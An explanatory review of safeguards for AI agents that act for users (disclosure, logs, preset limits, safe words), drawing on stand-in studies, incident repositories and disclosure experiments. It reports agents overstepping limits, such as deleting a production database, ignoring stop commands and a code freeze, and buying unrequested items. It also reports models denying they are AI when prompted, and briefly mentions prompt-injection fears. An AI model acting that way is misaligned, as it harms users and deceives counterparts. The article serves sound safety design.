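# Disclosure, conversation logs, preset boundaries and safe words for AI agents that act for users

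## Agents that act for a person and the controls proposed for them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do things such as search the web, write a file, send a message or pay a bill. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their self-direction. An agent plans its own steps toward what the user wants, looks at the results and adjusts. Many agents work only with their user's own files. A representative is an agent that speaks or acts for its user with other people or services. It sits in on a meeting, answers messages, negotiates a price or buys something, and whoever is on the other end takes what it says as coming, more or less, from the user.

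Designers have proposed four safeguards for agents that act for a person: telling others that an AI is involved, keeping logs that the user can review and correct, setting limits in advance, and agreeing on a word or command that stops the agent immediately. Some of these agents are already used in offices. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes one that answers questions for an employee in Teams meeting chats and Outlook, using material the employee can open. It handled 158 questions in one hour-long session. Microsoft says about 90% of its answers are satisfactory but doesn't explain who judged them. At that rate, a session of that size would produce about 16 unsatisfactory answers, though they would be labeled as the agent's.

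*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined meeting in which three colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol, plan the layout of a new laboratory in virtual reality. Carol can't attend because she is traveling in a different time zone, so she writes down her views on each agenda item and sends an agent in her place. The agent answers Alice and Bob's questions from her notes. If the notes don't cover a question, it says Carol will reply later. An agent that takes the user's place in a conversation or meeting is a stand-in.

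Daniel, an invented user, has given a personal agent access to his mailbox and a payment card. He asks it to move a hotel booking back by a week. The agent finds the confirmation, writes to the hotel, agrees on a new rate with the clerk and pays the difference. Carol can call Alice to correct her stand-in if she finds out that it misstated her view, but if Daniel's agent cancels the old booking before the hotel confirms the new one, the room may be gone by the time he reads his mail.

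Carol and Daniel are the users. The agent acts for them and is meant to follow their wishes. Alice, Bob and the hotel clerk are counterparts, who deal with the agent but did not choose it. The provider is the company that supplies the agent. It decides which controls exist and may have licensed the model from someone else.

*Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), a paper on group discussion, distinguishes surrogates, which take part using their own judgment, from proxies, which only voice points the user has written. A proxy can deliver a remark badly or at the wrong moment, but it has little room to invent one, so disclosure, conversation logs, preset boundaries and safe words matter most for surrogates.

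### How the agent loop runs

Between the model and the world sits the harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to tools, memory and accounts, and that can block or stop it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin places the same basic loop at the heart of every agent. Applied to Daniel's request, it goes like this:

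1. The harness assembles a text for the model to read, known as the context. It holds the provider's instructions, a list of available tools, notes on when to ask permission, and Daniel's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a message to Daniel or a request to use a tool, such as a search of his mailbox for the hotel's name.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it.
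4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole text again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool request in it. Control then returns to Daniel.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before that last step, as Bolin notes, and Daniel need not see any of them.

Nothing the model writes has an effect outside the conversation until the harness acts on it. A harness with a rule against payments over $200 can therefore refuse a payment regardless of what the model has written. If the same rule is typed into the conversation, it becomes part of the context and holds only if the model gives it enough weight. Codex attaches a role to each piece of context to indicate its priority, with system and developer messages ranking above the user's, but a high priority doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a rule. Anthropic uses the word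 "harness" more loosely, for instructions as well as guardrails, and gives the example of a harness that tells Claude to flag any expense over $100. Such a rule could be in a prompt or in code, and the difference matters to the person relying on it.

Bolin explains that a model can read only so much text at once, so Codex replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter version. An early instruction may then remain only in condensed form. Bolin also says that Codex confines its own tool for running commands, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If Daniel connected a payment service to an agent designed this way, the service would need its own spending cap.

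### The stand-in studies

Leong, Tang and colleagues (2024), a team from MIT and Microsoft Research, tried sending a likeness to meetings before Bai and colleagues did. In *Dittos*, they proposed agents that look and sound like an absent person and have some of that person's knowledge. They held focus groups with 24 people, then had 39 people from a large technology company, split into ten groups, meet with a Ditto and with a "Delegate" that did not resemble the absent colleague. The study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates what is presented to participants as a machine. The Ditto in particular showed promise in creating a sense of presence and trust and in informing decisions. The meetings also raised problems of etiquette, professional reputation and accountability.

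In the position paper *Dittos*, Cutrell, Tang and colleagues (2026) reflect on three years of building these agents. They write that people may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI system produces both, which means the likeness adds trust that the system has not earned. In their own lab, they saw Dittos confidently say things the real person would never say, invent memories and derail meetings. They give no counts, so it is hard to know how common these failures were, but their account shows that the failures the safeguards are meant to address do occur in working systems used among friendly colleagues.

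Bai and colleagues moved the stand-in into virtual reality and added a way for the absent user to respond later, after putting on a headset and watching the recording from the stand-in's position. In their first study, 15 pairs of people who already knew each other met the stand-in for a fictional friend called Lee and spent about seven minutes planning a weekend. A researcher, not an AI, listened in and triggered the stand-in's prepared replies about the place, the activity and the food. For everything else, the stand-in promised a later reply. Each participant then watched the meeting back from Lee's position.

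Fourteen of the 15 groups took Lee's preferences into account in their final decision. The researcher had told every pair to do so, and no group met without a stand-in for comparison, so it is unclear how much the stand-in added. About 73% of participants felt that three people had been in the meeting. But on a questionnaire about social presence, the sense of being together with someone, they rated Lee roughly three quarters of a standard deviation below their live partner, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.97 on one of the two scales. Bai and colleagues call the gap medium to large and suspect that the stand-in's limited replies caused it. After watching recordings of themselves, 87% wanted to treat the stand-in differently next time. Many had thought they were including Lee but saw that they had often ignored him.

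The second study recruited 15 new people, who each watched two of the recorded meetings as if they had sent the stand-in themselves. They could read its replies in a text panel and pause to record comments, and 73% left some. Two thirds said that hearing the others ask them questions made them feel part of the conversation, but being unable to change the outcome spoiled the effect. One viewer objected that they were a poor swimmer, then heard the group pick a beach anyway.

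One participant hoped the stand-in would consult its user before any important decision. Some refused to share personal information with it because they feared other attendees would use prompt injection (planted instructions) to make it reveal that information.

Bai and colleagues propose safeguards only in the discussion that follows their results. They recommend tagging AI-generated content, keeping conversation logs for the user to review, setting boundaries beforehand, and letting people intervene live, including through "safe words" that pause the stand-in. They also suggest an opening disclaimer that the stand-in may not reflect the user's thoughts, and symbols to separate replies the user has verified from those the stand-in generated. They call the protective measures essential, but they measured none of them and built none in the form they recommend. Their prototype did include some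 similar features. The promise to reply later works as a narrow boundary, the recording and text panel provide part of what a log would, and the comment button allows a late correction. The prototype had nothing like a safe word and didn't need one, because a researcher triggered every line. For the same reason, the studies were unlikely to catch a stand-in making an unwanted remark. They also didn't test disclosure, since every participant knew from the start that Lee had sent a stand-in.

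In the same paper, Bai and colleagues describe a later prototype that runs on a language model. Software transcribes the meeting. The model, either Google's Gemma 3 running locally or one of OpenAI's, writes a reply from the user's profile and agenda notes, and a synthetic voice based on a ten-second sample speaks it. The stand-in also speaks unprompted when the discussion reaches a topic its user cares about. Safeguards would matter here because the stand-in can say things nobody scripted, but they report no user study of this version. The system stores transcripts, but their stated purpose is to support a future feature for users who can join part of a meeting, not review or correction.

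### Inspecting, correcting, bounding and halting

Together, the four safeguards let people inspect, correct, limit and stop what an agent does. These powers differ mainly in when they apply.

Bounding happens before the agent acts. Carol restricts her stand-in to three agenda items. Daniel caps what his agent may spend, or uses permissions like those Anthropic offers, which let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Halting happens while the agent is running, as when somebody says the agreed word because the stand-in has started giving away Carol's bench space. Inspection happens both during and after. Disclosure lets Alice know, as she listens, that she is hearing a machine, and a log lets Carol find out the next morning what the stand-in told Alice. Correction usually comes last and depends on inspection, since Carol cannot retract a statement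 she doesn't know about.

Most of these powers belong to users rather than counterparts. The hotel clerk may learn from a disclosure that an AI wrote the email, but cannot see Daniel's log or set his spending cap. It is less settled who should be able to halt an agent. Bai and colleagues raise the possibility of letting attendees control an overzealous stand-in, so that Alice could use the safe word as well as Carol could. That seems sensible when Carol is not watching the meeting, but it would also let a counterpart silence her stand-in at an awkward moment.

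One power can substitute for another only in some circumstances. Correction works well for a mistaken remark, because Alice and Bob are still there to hear the right version. It works badly for a payment to a stranger or the loss of a file with no backup. Halting works only if someone is watching and notices the act before it is finished. Of the four powers, only bounding can prevent harm from an act that is both fast and irreversible. But bounding takes effort, and Bai and colleagues point out that if the user had to control everything a stand-in produced, preparing it would take so much work that there would be less point in sending one.

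### Reported failures

Evidence on where these powers have been missing comes mainly from public failures. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood in June 2026. They searched by product name, by the repositories' "agentic" tag and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, then removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They checked each against its news sources and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and the people around it, leaving 695 incidents.

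Two researchers wrote short descriptions of what broke down in 200 of these incidents and grouped them into 12 failure modes over more than sixteen rounds of revision. They also coded autonomy as low when the user takes part each time the agent contributes, and high when the agent leads and the user delegates, approves or observes. To test the scheme, they each coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement was strong for judgments of this kind, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

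Nine of the modes relate to the safeguards. Wang and colleagues did not sort them by safeguard, so the matches in the last column of the table are approximate.

| Failure mode | Incidents (of 695) | Of these, high autonomy | Nearest power or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | Inspect: disclosure |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | Inspect: provenance labels |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | Inspect: logs |
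| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Inspect and correct: log review |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | Bound: preset limits |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Bound and halt |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | Halt, but too late |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 17 | Halt |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Correct |

An incident can fall under several modes, so the rows overlap and do not add up to a total.

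Boundary violation is the largest category, at more than a third of the corpus. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen. A preset limit could have blocked that purchase. But 170 of the 261 cases involve low-autonomy systems. In one of these, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which no spending cap or list of permitted contacts would have prevented. Most of the 224 provenance cases involve a single piece of content credited to the wrong source, such as newspaper articles that ChatGPT made up. A label recording whether Carol approved her stand-in's answer addresses a narrower problem.

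The figures on intervention are more informative about representatives. In 60 incidents people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it. Of these, 54 were high-autonomy cases, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. Attempts to stop or take over failed in 42 incidents, 17 of them at high autonomy, as when an agent kept deleting a user's inbox despite repeated stop commands. Among the reported high-autonomy failures, people had no meaningful chance to intervene about three times as often as they tried and failed. Even a perfectly reliable safe word would not have helped in most of those 54 cases, which is a reason to rely more on limits set in advance. Those limits can also fail, as when a coding agent ignored an explicit code freeze.

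Wang and colleagues treat bounding, stopping and reversing as one capacity, used before, during and after the agent acts. They argue that current products offer little of it between full delegation and switching the agent off. People who regained control often did so from outside the conversation, through a second device or an administrator. In their view, the failures depend less on how capable the model is than on how much the agent does before the user is next involved, which is set by whoever deploys it. However, all 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy. Some of the contrast between the two levels is also between old products and new ones, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones cluster in the later years.

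These numbers count failures that somebody noticed, reported and entered in a repository. They can't be converted to failure rates because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period. Wang and colleagues warn that the record probably favors severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures caught inside organizations rarely reach it. Their search also missed some incidents in the repositories. They screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, and 23 qualified. The same share of all 2,775 would mean roughly 230 more incidents, though the 23 they found all fitted the existing modes.

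The incident data have two gaps that matter particularly for representatives. First, the repositories do not record whether an approval step existed or whether anyone could have undone the result, so the counts do not show whether a safeguard was missing or was present but did not work. Second, none of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, as would happen if the hotel used its own agent to answer Daniel's. Wang and colleagues consider this the case most likely to require a new failure mode.

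## Disclosing that an AI is speaking or acting

A counterpart can learn four things from disclosure: that the speaker is an AI (identity), whom it represents (the principal), what it may agree to on that person's behalf (authority), and whether the user wrote, approved or never saw a particular statement (provenance). A product can disclose one of these without the others. A mark that shows provenance is a provenance label.

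Suppose Alice emails Carol to ask for the laboratory floor plan by Friday, and Carol's agent replies from Carol's address: "Friday works. You'll have it by noon." The label on the reply affects what Alice can conclude from it.

| Label on the reply | What Alice can infer | What she cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carol has accepted Friday (perhaps wrongly) | That anyone or anything but Carol wrote it |
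| Identity: "An AI wrote this message" | Software chose the words | Whether Carol dictated the answer, read it or knows about it |
| Principal: "Carol's AI agent wrote this message for her" | The agent works for Carol, so questions should go to her | Whether Carol lets it accept deadlines |
| Authority: "Carol's agent may accept deadlines for her" | Carol agreed in advance to be held to such answers | Whether Carol has heard about Friday yet |
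| Provenance: "Carol approved this message" | Carol saw these words and stands by them | How carefully she read them, or who drafted them |

Alice benefits most from being told that the agent had authority to agree or that Carol approved the reply, because either one gives her a reason to hold Carol to Friday. If she knows only that Carol's agent wrote the reply, she has something closer to a prediction that Carol will accept. A label can also be false, for example if a model writes its own statement of authority and overstates what Carol allowed. It would be safer for the harness to fill in that line from Carol's settings.

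Authority matters even more when the user has power over the person the agent is dealing with. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined AI clones of managers. Participants worried about accountability and blurred authenticity, and wanted clear boundaries on what a clone could do. If a clone gives an employee a new deadline, the employee needs to know whether the manager can later disown it.

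### Ways of telling a counterpart

An agent can open with a statement such as "I'm an AI agent speaking for Carol." Such a statement can name the principal and give the limits of the agent's authority, and everyone present hears it. But anyone who joins a meeting late will miss it, as will anyone who is later forwarded only one paragraph of an email.

A badge stays on the screen, so Bob would see it. But *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever deploys the agent has to add the badge, that people get used to it and stop noticing it, and that a phone call has no screen to put it on. The paper also shows how small the print is in the notices on Claude and Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Another problem is that a badge covers everything the agent says. If Carol's stand-in reads out a sentence she wrote and then improvises the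 next one, Alice sees the same badge for both.

Bai and colleagues propose symbols for verified and generated replies. Marking each utterance this way would let Alice rely on the first sentence and ask Carol about the second. In speech, the mark would have to be a short phrase or a sound, which could become tiresome in an hour-long conversation.

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, propose a similar distinction for "twin agents", their term for agents that represent the knowledge and views of a particular colleague. They say the interface should separate what the person wrote from what the agent has inferred, and the agent should point to a source, such as a project brief, where one exists. Alice could then check the brief. This is more useful than a general notice of AI involvement, but it only works for views that Carol has written down.

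Watermarks hide a signal in generated audio or text, and signed metadata attaches a tamper-resistant record to a file, so that somebody can show afterward that a machine made it. To use either, the counterpart has to know that a checking tool exists and how to read the result. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether Carol had approved the words.

### Disclosure on request

An agent can also wait until someone asks. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that every conversational model should say plainly that it is an AI whenever someone asks it directly, whatever role it is playing.

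Gausen and colleagues give three main reasons for building models to disclose that they are AI when asked. The behavior works on a website, in a phone system or inside another company's app, and a dishonest deployer cannot remove it as easily as a badge. People can check during the conversation, when it matters, whereas synthetic speech is still difficult to detect in live audio. And people who enjoy talking to an AI character can do so without constant reminders. They propose this as a minimum, alongside badges and provenance tools, and accept that it does not help people who never think to ask.

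Their rule distinguishes questions about identity from questions about role. The AI must always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it need not do so for "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about a role the AI can perform. This makes sense for companion apps, but it leaves a gap for representatives. Alice would naturally ask "Is this Carol?", which is arguably a question about role. A rule for representatives would have to treat it as a question about identity.

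To test whether current models disclose that they are AI, they put 20 versions of the identity question to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI and models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They asked each version ten times under each of 35 system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), for 7,000 text trials per model. GPT-4o and EVI also heard the questions in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 voice trials each. They counted evasive answers as failures to disclose. GPT-4o graded the answers and disagreed with human graders on two of 200.

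With a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. Giving the model a human name, sex and age cut the rate to under 50% for most of the text models, and telling it to stay in character cut it further. When instructed not to say it was an AI, every text model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of trials. Gausen and colleagues then added an instruction to always disclose when asked, but the rate under hostile prompts remained below 25%. GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

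The drop under role-play is the most relevant to stand-ins, since a designer who wants an agent to sound like Carol may well begin the prompt with "You are Carol". However, none of the prompts asked a model to represent a real person, and each trial was a single question in English with no prior conversation. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested, so the percentages may not describe current products. Still, the results show that deployers could strip out disclosure on request from these models with one sentence in a prompt, although the main advantage claimed for it is that they cannot.

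Gausen and colleagues recommend training models to keep disclosing that they are AIs even when instructed not to, and adding filters that detect identity questions and correct evasive answers. They considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always force disclosure. They call this a "safe word", though it would reveal the AI rather than halt it. They decided against it because people would have to learn the phrase, it would not suit every language, and an attacker would know exactly which response to train away. An honest provider of representatives can more easily have the harness attach a notice to every outgoing message, which works even if the model wouldn't disclose and Alice doesn't ask.

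### Identifying an agent to a website

When Daniel's agent books a room through a website, there may be no person to read a notice, so the agent has to identify itself to software. Browsers and agents send a line of text with each request, called a user-agent string, that names the program, but any program can send a false one. Providers can also publish the network addresses their agents use, or have the agent sign each request with a signature the site can check against a public key.

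*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 agents, found that the developers of seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six agents used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A signature proves which product sent a request, but not that a user asked for the action, such as a booking, or how much they agreed to spend.

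Sites already use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors may fetch, but providers disagree about whether it applies to an agent acting for a user. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person initiated the request. Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for such requests, and xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. The disagreement affects a lot of traffic. Page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to the Index, Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant and so may ignore the file. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

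*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a replacement, agents.txt, in which a site sets separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents and crawlers that collect training data. Each request would include the agent's purpose, and the server would automatically apply the matching rule. Subscribers' agents would also present a "delegation token", which is closer to proof of authority than anything in a user-agent string. The scheme needs a way to verify the stated purpose, since the operator of a training crawler would otherwise have a strong incentive to label it a personal agent.

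### Whether people can tell without being told

Disclosure would matter less if people could recognize an agent without being told. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this among friends with the Personal Imitation Game, in which one person chats by text with two hidden players, a friend and someone imitating that friend, and has to pick the real one.

In one study, researchers built an AI system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from over ten years of conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Before each reply, the system retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the rest of the material. Twenty friends, who had known him for two to 13 years, each chatted for up to ten minutes with both the author and the system. The friends believed the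 impostor was another friend.

Thirteen of the 20 picked the real author. Guessing would produce about ten correct answers, and with so few rounds the result is not statistically different from chance (95% interval 43% to 82%). When the researchers asked afterward whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The question may have prompted some of the suspicion, and there is no figure for how many people would have suspected an AI in a game without one.

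In a separate round, ten friends had to choose between the AI system and a human friend who was also imitating the author, and seven mistook the AI for the author. In an earlier set of 30 games with only human players, people identified their friend 17 times, which is also indistinguishable from chance. So part of the AI's success may reflect how hard it is to recognize anyone from ten minutes of text on an assigned topic.

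These numbers could be too high or too low for ordinary correspondence. The friends were looking for an impostor, which Alice would not be doing when she reads a routine email. But the rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the topic, and Alice could ask one. Some friends noticed overused emojis or a failure to push back when insulted, but a newer model might not show these signs. The study covers only one imitated man and 20 male friends, so it gives a reason not to count on people recognizing an imitation, but it can't establish a general detection rate.

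In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about what they would want to know. Fourteen were potential owners of a clone, and 18 were friends of six of those owners. The interviews covered imagined products, including a clone that chats from a person's profile and one that turns down invitations without revealing that it is a clone. The friends also spent five minutes talking to a chatbot built from the owner's messages, knowing that it was a chatbot.

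Recipients almost always wanted to know when they were dealing with a clone, and they reacted worst to the one that secretly declined invitations. Yet most participants thought disclosure should be decided case by case, and accepted that some uses would work only if the other person didn't know. Liu and colleagues found that people were less eager to disclose their own clones than to be told about someone else's. Owners had some reason to be reluctant, since six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased if someone handed the work of keeping in touch to a clone. Participants were reacting to mostly imaginary products, and may behave differently with real ones.

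A clone can give recipients a false impression of its owner. When a friend asked one clone to name the worst movie it had ever watched, it answered *The Room*, a popular choice online. The friend knew that the clone's owner had never seen the film, but a stranger would have had no way of knowing. Participants said they would be more likely to judge a person by the clone if they didn't already know the person well.

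Andersson and Elmqvist consider a twin agent to have failed if it passes for its user. They hold that it should represent a colleague's perspective but never impersonate the colleague or make commitments on the colleague's behalf. The unlabeled email accepting Friday violates both prohibitions. But the ban on commitments would be hard to apply to Daniel's agent, which is useful because it can agree on a rate with the hotel. For agents that make transactions, it seems more practical to keep the ban on impersonation and state openly what the agent is authorized to do.

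Andersson and Elmqvist also explain why knowing that an agent is speaking may not be enough. If Alice doubts something Carol's twin has told her, the twin may have incomplete information about Carol, the model may have made something up, or Carol may really hold a view that Alice didn't know about. Alice cannot tell which from the conversation alone, and voicing doubt may feel like doubting Carol. Andersson and Elmqvist recommend an easy way to check with the real person. Their analysis comes from design discussions for a system still under construction, not from an experiment.

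### The case for always disclosing

The argument that a representative should disclose every time, without waiting for a question, rests on four premises:

1. The information matters to the counterpart's decisions. If Alice knew that an agent had accepted Friday, she might ask Carol to confirm before booking the builders.
2. The counterpart cannot reliably find out alone.
3. The user or provider knows, and can pass the information on at little cost.
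4. Staying silent misleads the counterpart when the information matters, is hard to discover and is cheap to give.

The imitation study lends some support to the second premise. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) adds that people increasingly fail to distinguish AI text from human writing, even when they know a good deal about language models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that people distrust AI writing particularly in settings where they believe some of the content comes from AI and some doesn't. So if many users conceal their agents, people who write every word themselves may come under suspicion too.

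The fourth premise is weakest when the user has checked the message. If Carol read the reply and approved it, Alice is right to think that Carol has accepted Friday, and it matters much less whether software drafted it. Some recipients would still want to know, as people do with personal letters. But the argument is far stronger for messages the user has never seen, because the recipient is then likely to be mistaken about the thing she is relying on.

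Most objections concern the third premise. Adding a line to an email takes no effort, but it may make the recipient trust the user less or offer worse terms.

### What disclosure costs the user

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how much money being labelled an AI costs a player. They placed 2,234 people in groups of three that had to divide 12 points, over ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but all the players were people and none could see their own label. Any systematic gap between players labelled Human and players labelled AI therefore came from how others responded to the label.

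In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% (0.44 standard deviations) less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled Human. Of this gap, 29% arose because players labeled AI were included in fewer final agreements (83.5%, against 88.2% for players labeled Human). The rest arose because they received less when they were included. When players labeled Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the opponent labeled Human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. The earnings gap showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds.

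Some groups in the experiment also read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted for a human. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data don't quite rule out a small benefit from mentioning the human, but Daniel shouldn't expect much better treatment just because the clerk knows the agent acts for a person.

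A game in which American strangers split points is quite different from a hotel booking, where the clerk has a price list and wants the sale. Other games also give different results. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Once the players could communicate, people cooperated with an AI chatbot no less than with a human, and a single exchange of messages was enough. This may be because the chatbot announced a rule and kept to it. Another possible reason is that both players can gain from cooperation in this game, while in the bargaining game one player's extra point has to come from someone else.

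The main drawback of disclosing AI use in written work is lost trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that disclosing AI use lowered trust by making that use seem less legitimate, even among people who already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes their work and notes that the drop was smaller among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy. It also cites research by Rae in which readers who learned about the AI trusted the text's quality just as much but considered its creator less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites similar findings on messages, where recipients took disclosed AI use as a sign of insincerity. Carol's colleagues might therefore accept the content of her agent's email but think a little less of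 her.

The effect of a disclosure may depend on how detailed it is. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust and subscriptions, while both versions led people to check sources more often. With 40 participants, the study could have missed a modest loss of trust from the single line. Still, more checking with little loss of trust is roughly what a notice on an unreviewed email should achieve. A full label covering authority and provenance would be longer, but it might not have the same effect as a long account of how a newsroom used AI, because it shows Alice what she can count on.

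Some of the loss of trust is deserved, since Alice ought to rely less on an email that Carol has never read. In the bargaining game the penalty was undeserved, because a person had made every decision attributed to an AI, and a duty to disclose could expose Daniel to the same prejudice. But concealing the agent would mean getting better terms by letting the clerk believe something false. Better terms are a poor justification for concealment, even if they make it predictable.

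### How often people disclose unprompted

The best available counts of AI disclosure come from academic writing, where authors report help with a text, not an agent that acted for them. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found explicit statements that the authors had used an AI tool on the text in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. The search missed unusually worded statements, so the true shares are somewhat higher. However, the statements were concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, so the share of authors who would disclose without being asked is probably lower.

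Many more researchers use AI than disclose it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found words typical of language models in over 10% of papers. In a small sample of authors who disclosed their use, around 80% reported using AI for proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% for generating text. Surveys of researchers about their own use show a different balance, which suggests that people more readily disclose the less controversial uses. Letting an agent answer email unsupervised would be one of the more controversial uses.

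A required disclosure can still be uninformative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same disclosure in 95 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It contained all the expected details, but because the papers were unrelated, readers probably learned little about any of them from it. A standard footer on every message from Carol's address could be just as uninformative, particularly if it also appeared on the emails she wrote herself.

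Embarrassment seems to be one reason people don't disclose that they use AI in everyday correspondence. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails", and another would probably have been ashamed to admit it. Those more open to disclosure generally wanted to explain how they had used the AI, because they feared a bare label would suggest they had done none of the work. A provenance label such as "Carol approved this message" would partly address that concern.

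Readers and writers also disagree about when disclosure is needed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), people judged short descriptions of AI-assisted writing, and readers were more likely than writers to consider disclosure necessary. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. An agent that replies while its user is asleep might produce the same disagreement, so users left to decide seem likely not to disclose when the people receiving the replies most want it. Providers often don't make disclosure the default either. The Index found no documented default disclosure for 21 of its 30 agents.

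### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act places its main disclosure duty on providers. They must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. People must be told by their first interaction at the latest, so a model that disclosed only on request would not comply. Gausen and colleagues say the article took effect on 2 August 2026. The article also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, audio, images and video. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement, so some older products may not yet have to comply.

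The Act's separate duties for deployers (those who use an AI system under their own authority) do not cover purely personal, non-professional use. Daniel therefore has no duty under Article 50 to tell the hotel clerk about his agent. The provider probably has such a duty if it offers the agent as something that writes to people, although one could argue that the agent is intended to interact with Daniel and not with the clerk.

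Carol uses her stand-in for work, so the exemption for personal use doesn't cover her or her employer. The deployer must disclose a deepfake, which could include a synthetic copy of her voice that listeners would take for the real one. For text, the deployer's duty covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Her email about the floor plan isn't such material, so again only the provider's duty applies.

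California's bot law, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act, took effect on 1 July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who uses a bot is not liable if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot. Gausen and colleagues describe the law more broadly, as requiring AI systems to identify themselves.

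The California law applies to any person, so a private user is not exempt. But Daniel would violate it only if he intended to deceive, and failing to mention the agent while moving a booking would probably not be enough. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or mostly automated, so a mailbox that Daniel still uses himself may not qualify, even if his agent wrote the message to the hotel. Neither law requires anyone to tell the clerk how much Daniel has authorized the agent to spend, or whether he has seen the new rate.

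## Conversation logs, review and correction

A log is a record that software makes of each event as it happens. An agent that represents a user needs a conversation log of the messages it sends and receives, and an action log of what it does in files, accounts and services. If Daniel's agent writes "I've paid the difference" to the hotel, the conversation log will contain that message, but only the action log can show whether a payment went through.

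People often read something shorter than the log, such as a meeting summary or the agent's own report. A model writes the summary from the transcript after the meeting, and can leave out an important remark. The report is the agent's message to the user at the end of a task, describing what it did. Because a model writes both, either can be wrong even when the log is right.

### Where reports and logs disagree

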